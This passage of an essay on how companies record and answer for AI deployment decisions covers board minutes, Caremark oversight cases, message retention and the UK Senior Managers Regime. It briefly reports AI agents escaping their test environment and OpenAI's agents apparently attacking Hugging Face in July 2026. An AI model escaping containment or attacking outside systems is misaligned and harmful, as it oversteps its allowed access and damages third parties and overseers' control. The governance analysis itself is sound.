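A lower court had dismissed the case because it thought the shareholder was really complaining that Blue Bell's controls worked badly, which is not enough under *Caremark*. The Supreme Court disagreed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own. No committee dealt with food safety, the board set aside no regular time for it, and no rule required managers to report on it. The directors answered that managers regularly told them about "operational issues". Strine replied that managers touch on operations at every board meeting of every company, so accepting this answer would make the duty meaningless.

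The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and had to read the facts in the shareholder's favour. It did not find that the directors had acted in bad faith. But the inference from the minutes' silence was strong, because the minutes did include good news. A secretary who recorded a successful audit would probably also have recorded repeated listeria results if anyone had mentioned them.

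The same reasoning caused much more trouble for Boeing's insurers and directors. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that board meetings did not regularly cover safety. Boeing's lead director had told reporters that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. The shareholders used Boeing's own records to argue that neither claim was true. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports that the directors then agreed to settle for $237.5 million.

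Law firms changed their advice accordingly. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) told directors to give clear priority, in both their efforts and their records, to whatever is critical to the company. After the Boeing decision, Weil Gotshal (2021) stressed documenting safety oversight in a form the company could give to shareholders who ask for it.

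This advice makes minutes longer, but not necessarily more candid. Strine lists earlier suits that failed because the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. In one, the company had paid $50 million in fines over its failures under a banking law. A developer whose committee has "model safety" on every agenda has probably met much of the duty to have a system, even if the reports it receives are poor.

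The duty not to ignore warnings gives lawyers a reason to keep minutes vague. A minute recording that directors heard in June about agents escaping their test environment would show that the reporting system worked, but it would also lead people to ask what the directors did about it before July. For a lawyer, the safest minutes therefore show that the board regularly discussed safety but give few details of what it learned.

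Blue Bell sold little except ice cream, so the court readily treated food safety as central to its business. The same argument would be fairly easy to make about a company that mainly sells access to its models, but harder to make about Alphabet, which has many other products.

### The 2025 change to Delaware's records law

Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The Blue Bell and Boeing suits both relied on this right. Courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails as well, if the formal papers were not enough.

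On 25 March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which replaced this flexible approach with a list. The list includes board and committee minutes, the papers directors received in connection with a decision, and directors' independence questionnaires, but not emails. To get more, a shareholder normally has to show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the extra records are necessary. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

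A company has a good reason to keep minutes, because having them helps it keep its emails private. But without those emails, shareholders will find it harder to discover what the minutes omit. The Blue Bell complaint was persuasive because it compared the minutes with test results. A shareholder today would probably get the minutes easily, but might have to find the test results in a regulator's inspection reports if nobody had sent them to the board. No regulator inspects AI developers in that way, so their shareholders might have nothing to compare with the minutes.

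The records changes are still in place, but Delaware's highest court has not ruled on them. Its decision in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on 27 February 2026 was about other parts of the same law. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), the court upheld new protections for deals in which directors or others have a conflict of interest, and let them apply to earlier deals. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) identifies these provisions as Sections 1 and 3 of the bill. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* confirms that the court did not address the records changes, which amended Section 220.

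### The Commonwealth Bank's missing challenge

In November 2018 Catherine Livingstone, chair of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, testified to a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses. Regulators had warned the bank in 2016 about breaches of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. She said she had challenged management about this at a board meeting in October 2016, when she was a director but not yet chair. The minutes recorded that managers had presented a regulatory report and that "matters were discussed".

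Malay Mail (2018) reports that Livingstone, questioned by the inquiry's barrister Rowena Orr, accepted that the minutes did not record a very significant exchange, but pointed out that she was speaking under oath. In The Conversation's *So what's a secretary to do?*, she explained that minutes don't usually record a discussion word for word. That is true, but the minutes could have noted in a single line that a director had questioned the bank's response.

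Andrew Mohl, another director at the time, emailed some colleagues on 23 November 2018 to say that he didn't remember the challenge, and that several other directors and executives had told him they didn't either. The email became public in 2020. In *Tall Mohl tale plays at Livingstone*, Rogers suspected that someone had leaked it to influence the choice of the next chair. Livingstone stood by her evidence.

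The bank hired an outside lawyer to investigate the differing recollections, then claimed legal privilege over his report, according to Bednall. The royal commission made no finding about the minutes. Outsiders therefore still can't tell whether Livingstone made the challenge. Fuller minutes would have been her best evidence if she did, and could have corrected her memory two years later if she didn't.

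Bednall sees minutes increasingly recording debate and challenge, and directors increasingly checking that their own points are there when they settle the text. This makes minutes more useful to a reader, but a recorded challenge needs some checking, because a sentence that a director adds in December about a question she asked in October is weaker evidence than the secretary's note from the day.

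### How often directors dissent

Some of the best evidence on what happens in boardrooms comes from companies that record nearly everything. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) studies 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake and whose minutes set out what each person said. The working paper, *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), covers one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. For it, Schwartz-Ziv read and hand-coded 4,758 pages of minutes from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

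At the average company, directors voted unanimously on all but 3.3% of decisions. They rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or in part, in about 2.5% of cases. Yet disagreement was common before the vote. Directors who had argued against a proposal often voted for it once they saw they were in the minority.

Two of the boards wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One made its chief executive come back with a smaller budget. The other approved the budget its chief executive had proposed, after he said that such interference was close to a vote of no confidence. Ordinary minutes of that second meeting could truthfully record unanimous approval without mentioning that the directors had thought the budget far too high.

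The boards had more than one option to consider in only 1% of cases. This matters when reading a deployment file, because a committee that sees a single proposal to release a model can only accept it, reject it or ask for something else. Still, in 63% of meetings the boards asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

The sample is small, and ministers appointed the directors, so the rates may differ at a private company. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also give the number of decisions as 1,422 in some places and 1,037 in another, so the percentages may be only approximate. They still give some idea of what is normal. If a board splits on 3.3% of its votes and takes 40 votes a year, it has about a one in four chance of a year with no recorded split. A year of unanimous votes at an AI developer's safety committee would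 therefore be weak evidence that its members agreed.

### What recording does to a debate

An obvious remedy for the gaps in minutes is to record the whole meeting. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee did this for years, though most of its members didn't realise that transcripts survived. They found out in late 1993, when the committee agreed, under pressure from Congress, to publish the transcripts with a delay of about five years. Researchers could then compare how members talked before and after they knew that the public would eventually read what they said.

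*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses transcripts of Federal Reserve policy meetings from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. This is a better measure of disagreement than votes, because members who disagreed in discussion often voted with him. After 1993 members became less likely to voice disagreement. Greenspan's reputation was also growing in those years, which could explain part of the change.

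Hansen, McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) used software to sort members' statements by topic throughout Greenspan's chairmanship, from 1987 to 2006. It compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more to prove to outside readers. This comparison should largely remove the effect of anything that influenced all members equally, such as a calmer economy.

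The researchers found that newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when they described the economy, but took less part in the discussion of what to do about it. Newer members also became more influential, as measured by how far their choice of topics affected what others talked about later. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss of open argument.

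A safety committee can't assume the same balance between better preparation and reluctance to disagree. Better preparation would help if the committee's main problem is that members don't read the test results. If they read them carefully but hesitate to contradict the chief executive, a transcript could make matters worse. Both studies measure the effect of people expecting publication. A recording that only an examiner could hear might inhibit people less, although directors would still worry that a court could order the company to hand it over.

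### What a missing objection proves

The more often a company records objections, the more likely it is that nobody objected at a meeting whose minutes contain none. Suppose a director objects to a release at 50 of 100 meetings. If the secretary records one objection in ten, 95 sets of minutes contain no objection, but someone objected at 45 of those meetings, or 47%. That is close to the 50% rate for all meetings, so the silence is almost no evidence either way. If the secretary records nine in ten, 55 sets contain no objection and someone objected at five of those meetings, or 9%, so the silence is fairly good evidence that nobody objected.

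A reader can estimate how consistently a company records objections from the rest of its minutes. If they show directors questioning the budget and the office lease but nobody questioning a model release, the contrast is suspicious. Events known from other sources, such as the two delays that Zico Kolter says OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested, are an even better test. An examiner can give more weight to the absence of objections in other months if the minutes of those meetings record both requests and the reasons for them, but should give it none if they record only that the committee "reviewed launch readiness".

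Even when minutes accurately record no dissent, the directors may not all have agreed. On the Israeli boards, many directors gave up an objection before the vote, and a director may also raise a doubt with the chief executive by phone and never bring it to the meeting. Minutes are stronger evidence that a board had no routine for discussing safety. If the minutes of one meeting don't mention safety, whoever wrote them could have left it out, but omission is hard to accept as the explanation for two years of minutes with no safety report, no scheduled discussion and no follow-up questions.

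### Better ways to record disagreement

| Remedy | What a reader gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | Why the committee accepted the risk and which alternatives it rejected | Lawyers may write the reasons after the meeting |
| Named dissent | Who objected, and to what | Directors may object mainly to protect themselves, or only in private |
| Retained drafts | What someone removed, and when | Secretaries may write a blander first draft |
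| Interviews | What people said outside the meeting, and how strongly | Memories differ, as they did at the Commonwealth Bank |
| Full recording | Nearly everything | Members may argue less openly |

Recording the reasons would help most with deployment decisions, because they are useful even when everybody agrees. The committee should settle them before the meeting ends. The secretary could read out two or three sentences giving the decision, the main argument against it and why the committee was not persuaded. Any director could then correct them. This would take perhaps five minutes, and it would have settled the argument about October 2016 while everyone was still present.

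If minutes name the directors who object, a director may think harder about her objection, or may decide that raising it isn't worth the trouble. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving the names of staff who challenge a decision only to a supervisor. Doing the same for directors would keep their names from colleagues and journalists, though perhaps not from a court.

Keeping the first draft takes almost no effort. Usually it will differ from the final minutes only in spelling and tone. But if the draft records that a director "asked for another week of testing" and the approved version records that she "asked about the testing timetable", a reader will want to know who made the change. Drafts do contain mistakes, and lawyers will object that an opponent could exploit them. A company can deal with most of this objection by keeping a short explanation with each substantive correction.

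Interviews can add to even the fullest minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also interviewed directors to learn how some chief executives had come to leave. In at least two of the four cases in their sample, the board had forced out a chief executive who appeared to have left by choice. An examiner at an AI developer could ask each committee member, within a week of a release, what the strongest argument against it had been. If five members give the same answer and the draft minutes omit it, the secretary can still add it.

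## Messages outside official channels, and how long records are kept

The strongest argument against a release may never reach a committee, because the people running the launch can settle it by message. Suppose a committee is due to decide on Thursday whether to release a model. On Tuesday night the head of testing writes in a group chat that she wants a week to repeat a failed test. The head of product asks whether a warning in the system card would do instead. The chief executive adds a thumbs-up to that question, and the head of testing gives in. On Wednesday staff draft a recommendation to release the model with a warning, and on Thursday the committee approves it.

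The recommendation and the minutes are accurate, but the choice between a delay and a warning had been made by Tuesday night, and the only record of it is a few lines of text and an emoji. An examiner who has only the formal papers won't know that anyone considered a delay.

If the three executives used a private app such as WhatsApp or Signal, the company never had a copy of their messages. Business messages sent through an app or account that the company does not archive are called off-channel messages. If the executives used the company's own chat system, the company had a copy but may have deleted it automatically a few weeks later.

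### What Wall Street firms must keep

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires American brokers to keep the messages they send and receive about their business for at least three years. Investment advisers must keep messages for five years, but only those on subjects such as their advice and clients' orders. A firm that fails to keep a required message breaks these rules, even if the message was harmless and nobody ever asks for it.

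In December 2021 the SEC (2021) announced a $125 million penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities, JPMorgan's brokerage business, which admitted widespread and longstanding failures to keep staff messages. Many similar cases followed. *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (Stark, Druehl and DeNault, 2024) describes a round of cases against 26 firms in August 2024, and BCLP's *SEC off-channel communications enforcement sweep continues* covers cases against another 12 in January 2025.

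| Announcement | Firms | Penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $125 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | Nearly $400 million | About $15 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | Over $63 million | About $5 million |

The firms differed in size and conduct, so the falling average doesn't prove that the SEC became more lenient. The SEC counted more than 100 firms and more than $2 billion in penalties since December 2021 in its results for the 2024 fiscal year, which BCLP quotes. Compliance Week puts total penalties at nearly $3.6 billion, including those from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. It also reports that the firms had to hire independent consultants to review how they keep messages and how they deal with staff who break the rules.

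In the SEC's 2022 settlements, the firms gathered messages from the personal devices of only a sample of senior and junior staff. JPMorgan had started earlier, around the middle of 2021, when it asked staff to search their own devices for messages going back to the start of 2018 and save those about work, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan bosses addicted to WhatsApp fuel $200 million in fines*. This method lets the person who sent an embarrassing message decide whether it was about work. But if one banker hands over an exchange and the other doesn't, investigators can see the omission and check the second banker's phone.

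The January 2025 round of SEC enforcement actions may have been the last. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* gives the change of administration as the reason. The rules would still apply if the campaign ended, but a firm that doesn't expect anyone to ask about its phones would have less reason to enforce them.

### Google's deleted chats

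Google's duty to keep chats came from lawsuits, not from the rules for brokers. Under American federal rules, a company that reasonably expects to be sued must keep evidence relevant to the dispute. It normally does this with a litigation hold, an instruction to staff and IT departments to stop deleting that material.

By default, Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. In a request for sanctions in its case over Google's search business, the Department of Justice (2023) argued that Google should have suspended this deletion in mid-2019. It also noted that turning the history on saved only later messages, so an employee who realised partway through a conversation that it mattered could lose the earlier ones. Google stopped the daily deletion only just before that request, according to a later filing by the Department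 of Justice. The government also accused Google of falsely claiming to have a hold in place that suspended automatic deletion, Legal Dive reports.

In a related dispute with Epic Games over Google's app store, Google replied that it had taken reasonable steps. It had handed over a huge number of contracts, emails and presentations, and saw no reason why the chats would contain anything unique. That is a fair point about most chats, but nobody could test it once they were deleted. According to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Judge James Donato had "little doubt" that the chats could have contained relevant evidence. He criticised Google for letting each employee decide what to keep and never checking what they did.

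Donato later told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, though it had plenty of other evidence. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in the search case but declined to punish it for the chats, though he warned companies that leave such choices to employees. Judge Leonie Brinkema also criticised Google's record-keeping when she ruled largely against it over advertising technology in April 2025, but she didn't need the missing chats to reach her decision.

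Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* describes a January 2025 motion in which Texas and other states allege that Google told staff to discuss work in unsaved chats because no court would see them. If a court accepts that, it will be a worse finding than neglect. The archive will be empty whether someone forgot to change a default or the company instructed staff to avoid making a record, so an examiner should ask for the messages and training materials that told staff which setting to use.

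### The messages that survived at OpenAI

The memo that Ilya Sutskever gave OpenAI's directors before they dismissed Sam Altman consisted largely of other people's messages. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy of his October 2025 testimony posted on the forum LessWrong, records that the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots after he had talked to them about Altman. He got most or all of the screenshots from Mira Murati, and the memo was 52 pages long. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a higher figure from The New Yorker of about 70 pages, which includes what Sutskever wrote about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to the magazine, the material drew on Slack messages and personnel documents.

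Sutskever agreed under questioning that he had sent the memo as a kind of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Directors who could open it only briefly would have found it hard to check Altman's answers against it later. The memo survived and became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified that his lawyers also had a copy of the memo about Brockman.

One colleague had supplied nearly all of the fifty pages of screenshots, though they could look like evidence from many witnesses. One section covered what Altman had told Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, on sending GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and testified that he didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". A reader with access to OpenAI's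 Slack could have read the whole conversation around each screenshot, then asked the people mentioned.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found that the later inquiry by outside lawyers produced no written report. If so, Sutskever's screenshots may be a fuller record of the directors' concerns than anything the official inquiry left.

The 2026 trial made more of these messages public. Ortutay and O'Brien quote texts from the days after the dismissal, when Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exhibits also included her texts with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, from 17 to 21 November 2023. Such messages can show when someone learned something, to within minutes, but they are less reliable as evidence of motive. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no smoking-gun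 document or text after two weeks of testimony, and the judge expected the verdict to depend on whom the jurors believed.

### When a company has to hand over its reasons

Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI over its training data, and they want to know why it deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2, that came from the pirate library Library Genesis. The reason matters because courts can award higher damages if a company infringed copyright wilfully.

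OpenAI withheld many of its internal messages, claiming they were legal advice. On 1 October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that claim for most of the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). They included a Slack conversation about the data deletion among ten people, mainly technical staff. The claim failed because most of the messages contained no request for legal advice and the lawyers in the chat hardly took part, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a blog post that quotes the order. Adding a lawyer to a deployment channel would therefore not be enough to keep its messages from a court.

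In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion as well. The company had given "non-use" of the datasets as a reason for deleting them, then claimed its reasons were privileged. Its position had shifted several times, according to the passages of the order in New York Daily News (2025). Wang held that OpenAI could not argue it had acted in good faith and also block questions about what it was thinking. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that the order covers 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion. Wang refused to treat the lawyers' messages as part of a crime or fraud. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling and intended to appeal.

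The same argument could arise over a deployment. If a developer defends a harmful release by saying that its executives honestly believed the safeguards were adequate, the other side will ask for the executives' messages about it, possibly including those to lawyers. But Wang's order concerns a copyright claim in which the company's state of mind affects the damages, so courts may not apply it as broadly in other kinds of cases.

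AI developers have also begun to accuse each other of destroying evidence. In February OpenAI (2026) told a federal court that xAI, Musk's AI company, had systematically destroyed documents relevant to a competition lawsuit that xAI had brought. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026), OpenAI claims that xAI told its employees to use tools that delete messages after a set time. OpenAI also asked the court to appoint a forensic examiner, according to The Decoder. Welch's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026) reports that Apple made a similar accusation against OpenAI on 31 August, in a lawsuit over trade secrets. OpenAI called that dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". Both accusations come from an opponent in court, so neither is good evidence of what the accused company did.

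### Which duty covers a deployment decision

A broker's general duty to keep records applies whether or not anyone is suing. A litigation hold starts when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation, and covers only material relevant to it. A voluntary policy covers whatever records the company chooses, and the company can change it.

Some AI laws specify how long developers must keep formal safety documents, but no American law seems to require them to keep staff messages about a release, the way brokers must keep their business messages. A developer that isn't being sued, or likely to be, can therefore decide for itself how long to keep those messages.

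The length of that policy can determine what investigators later find. OpenAI does not seem to have published how long it keeps internal messages. On 20 July 2026, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If it deleted messages after 30 days, a hold that started that day would have saved messages from 20 June onwards, including the incident responders' advice of 27 June, but not what staff wrote in May about the strange traffic. With a 90-day policy, the hold would have saved the May messages too, because it would have reached back to 21 April.

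Those messages could disappear without anyone acting improperly. Federal courts can order a company to make up for evidence it lost by failing to take reasonable steps, but they can tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit would normally not justify either response. California's lawsuit over the attack now obliges OpenAI to keep records relevant to the case, but not every message about an unrelated release next spring.

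### A retention rule for deployment decisions

A developer could close most of this gap with a short rule.

| Question | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which messages? | All work messages of anyone who tests, recommends, challenges or approves a model, and everything in incident channels |
| For how long? | One year; for messages connected with a release, until three years after the company withdraws the model |
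| What about private apps? | Staff copy any work message into the archive within two working days |
| Who can delete? | Only a records officer outside the product and research teams, who logs the reason |
| Who checks? | An outside reviewer, every quarter |

The rule selects messages by person and channel rather than by subject, so that nobody has to recognise an important message when it arrives, which OpenAI's engineers could not do in May. When the company opens a deployment file, it should apply the longer retention period to the previous year's messages from the people involved. If it releases a model in September 2026 and withdraws it two years later, it would keep those messages until September 2031.

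Sixty people who each send 50 messages a day produce 750,000 messages in a year of 250 working days. But an examiner would usually start with the two days before an approval, about 6,000 messages, and search those for the model's name.

Checking private phones is harder. Suppose that 12 of the 60 people regularly discuss releases on a private app and the reviewer picks ten people at random. The chance of picking at least one of them is about 91%. If only two people use the app this way, the chance falls to about 31%, and those two could be the chief executive and the head of product. The reviewer should therefore check the people with authority every time and sample the rest.

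The reviewer can also look for gaps in the archive without examining anyone's phone. If two executives normally exchange 40 messages a day but sent none in the two days before a launch, they were probably talking somewhere else. Messages that suggest moving a conversation to another app are even easier to find.

### Privacy, candour and phone calls

Staff have good reasons to object to anyone searching their phones. A phone contains family and medical information, and may contain messages to a journalist, a union or a regulator. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, its employees could reasonably fear that a search for missing records would be used to find leaks. The reviewer should therefore work for an outside firm, search only messages from a few agreed weeks, and pass on only work messages about a release. Anyone who reports a concern to an outside body should be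 able to exclude that exchange from the search. This would make the check less complete, but staff would be more likely to cooperate.

Engineers may also write less freely if they know that a lawyer could quote their casual messages five years later. Recording made newer Federal Reserve officials less willing to argue, and something similar could happen in a testing channel, where half-formed worries are often the most useful messages. Most staff already know that their employer can read the chat system, so a longer retention period might affect how they write less than new recording would. A company could reduce the effect further by letting managers read the archive only for a stated purpose and by never using it for performance reviews.

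People can also talk instead of writing. No retention rule can prevent this, and a strict one will encourage it. But a release involves dozens of people in several teams, so executives can't conveniently run all of it by phone. The company could require anyone who gives an oral instruction that changes a release, a test or a restart to confirm it in one written line the same day. In the example, the head of testing would write on Tuesday night that she had dropped her request for another week after the chief executive chose a warning instead, and the committee could ask her about it on Thursday.

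## Making a named executive answer for a deployment

Even if the head of testing writes her line and the committee reads it, it may be nobody's job to answer for the release. If the model later causes harm, she can say that she gave way, the head of product can say that he only asked a question, and the chief executive can say that the committee approved it. British regulators had the same difficulty with banks after the 2008 crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission said that an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" had blocked action against senior bankers, according to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* (2022).

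The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answer for named parts of a firm. It began with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions in March 2016, according to the FCA. It expanded to insurers in 2018 and to about 48,000 other financial firms in 2019.

### What a senior manager signs up to

The FCA and PRA, which run the regime together, designate certain top jobs, including chief executive, finance chief, risk chief and chairs of the main board committees. For most of these jobs, a firm can't appoint anyone until a regulator has approved the person as fit for the role.

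Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for. Larger firms also keep a responsibilities map that shows how the jobs fit together. A supervisor can compare the statements with the map to look for tasks that nobody holds, or that two people each believe belong to the other.

If the firm then breaks a rule, the Duty of Responsibility lets the regulator act against the senior manager in charge of that area for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. The regulator has to prove that a manager failed to act reasonably under the Duty of Responsibility. Parliament had intended to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime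 started.

Managers still have a strong reason to keep evidence, because an investigation may begin years after the event and they will want to show what they asked and what they were told. A chief operating officer who doubts a supplier's test results is better off asking for them by email than in the corridor. This should leave an examiner with a fuller file, although some questions will have been asked mainly to protect the person asking.

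There is also a criminal offence, created by the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A senior manager commits it by taking or agreeing to a decision that causes a bank to fail, or by not trying to prevent such a decision. The manager must have known at the time that the decision might cause the failure, and their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. No one seems to have been prosecuted so far, which is not surprising because banks usually fail for several reasons at once. For an AI developer, the offence would need a different trigger, because a model could do enormous damage to other people without bankrupting the company that made it.

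### The migration at TSB

The most useful case for AI developers is a British bank's move to a new computer platform. TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, was still running on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. Like some model releases, the move was practically impossible to reverse.

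TSB made the switch over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but many customers could not get into their accounts, and there were problems with cards, phones and branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing the migration, and he was also accountable for the bank's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish company he had previously run. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes how the assurance he received about SABIS reached the board.

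| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asks its four critical suppliers to confirm that they are ready |
| 5 April | SABIS writes to Abarca that it is comfortable, although some tests and one supplier's answer are outstanding |
| 10 April | The last supplier answers, and TSB's board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option |
| 17 April | SABIS's remaining tests finish, and Abarca attests that SABIS is prepared |
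| 18 April | The board receives a 972-page memo recommending the migration |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrates |

The PRA found that the letter from SABIS and the suppliers' answers were partly statements of "good intention or expectation", and nearly all of them mentioned unfinished work. Abarca knew this, but he did not ask for an updated letter once the tests had finished, or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. His attestation to the board covered SABIS in one paragraph, which ended with "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

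The letter was in an electronic data room but not in the board's 972 pages of papers. The directors could not see from those papers how little support that sentence had. They could have asked for the letter, as Helen Toner reportedly asked for OpenAI's approvals, but the memo gave them no particular reason to.

Earlier, in October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported faults in services that TSB had already moved, and the chief risk officer told the board in a report that TSB still did not understand its full exposure to SABIS. SABIS depended on 85 suppliers, 11 of which did critical or important work. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

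The PRA found that Abarca breached the conduct rule by not getting enough assurance about SABIS, which it considered "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. In his favour, he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, and the PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. Nor did it fault him for failing to predict the configuration, capacity and coding problems that directly caused the disruption.

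The PRA set the penalty at 15% of his annual income of £777,357, or about £116,600, and took off 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, a little over five weeks' income. The two regulators together fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, nearly 600 times as much. He was fined five years after the migration, and a frontier AI developer would probably withdraw a model long before five years had passed.

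### How often regulators act

The FCA has brought few cases against senior managers. According to the FCA, it opened 12 investigations into them in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but its figures for 2024 show only one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) counted two cases since 2022 in which the FCA had taken action and 28 that it had closed without taking action.

City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* names Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, as one of only two senior managers who had received a final notice when the article was published. The FCA fined him £1.8 million and banned him, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine. His case was about a misleading letter to the regulator, and it is easier to judge whether a letter was misleading than whether an executive supervised a complicated project properly.

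By May 2026 neither regulator had brought a case under the Duty of Responsibility itself, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*. Lawyers there thought the regime was a good way to define responsibilities but had not provided the clearer route to enforcement its designers wanted.

The small number of enforcement cases could mean that managers behave better because they know who will be blamed, or that they have little to fear. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour. But firms have a reason to give their own supervisor an encouraging answer, and even managers who sincerely feel more careful may not make better decisions.

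HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) drew on 58 responses, many from financial firms and their trade associations. Most respondents supported individual accountability and wanted less paperwork. They were especially critical of the Certification Regime, which requires firms to confirm every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do them, and several called the certificate a formality. The responses are useful evidence about the burden, which firms know well, but much weaker evidence about whether the regime prevents harm.

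A better test would compare how often banks and insurers broke similar rules between 2016, when the regime first covered banks, and late 2018, when it was extended to insurers. If breaches fell by 20% at banks and 15% at insurers, the regime might account for about five percentage points of the banks' improvement. The comparison would be rough because banks and insurers face different risks, but it would not depend on asking managers whether they had improved.

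### The reforms since July 2025

In July 2025 the government and both regulators began consulting on how to halve the regime's burden. The first changes took effect in April 2026. Firms now have up to six months to tell regulators about changes to their statements and maps, according to National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026).

A bill that would allow larger changes reached Parliament in May, and the regulators published detailed proposals on 22 October. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that the proposals would abolish the Certification Regime and let firms fill some senior posts, including chair of the risk committee, by notifying the regulator without waiting for its approval. Chief executives would still need approval, and so would chief operating officers because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents. According to Katten's *FCA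 And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), managers appointed by notification would keep the same Duty of Responsibility, and the FCA expects annual compliance costs to fall by about 53% from £434.5 million.

The FCA also wants to remove the catch-all category under which Abarca held his post and move its responsibilities to other senior managers. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) says this would apply only to firms that the FCA alone regulates, which would exclude a bank like TSB, but Katten mentions no such limit. It adds that the regulators recognise lighter rules may bring more risk.

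These proposals are not final. The consultations close on 22 January 2027, and Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) gives 30 June as the target for final rules, which would take effect about six months later if Parliament passes the bill.

Under one proposal, firms would keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer routinely send revised versions to the regulators. At present, a regulator has its own copy of what an executive was responsible for. If the firm holds the only copy, an examiner will need the dated history of changes to it, because someone could quietly move a responsibility from one executive to another after an accident.

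### One model, five signatures

Suppose a frontier AI developer under similar rules wants to release a model that can operate a computer by itself. The company could divide responsibility for the release among five people.

| Role | What the person would sign | What an examiner would check |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The decision, and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether he answered the main objection before the company committed to a date |
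| Head of testing | Which tests finished, on which version, and what they could not measure | Whether the results match the version released |
| Head of safeguards and security | How well the protections worked, and which attacks nobody tried | Whether anyone retested them after the last change |
| Head of product | Where the model will run, who can use it and with which tools | Whether it was already running anywhere else |
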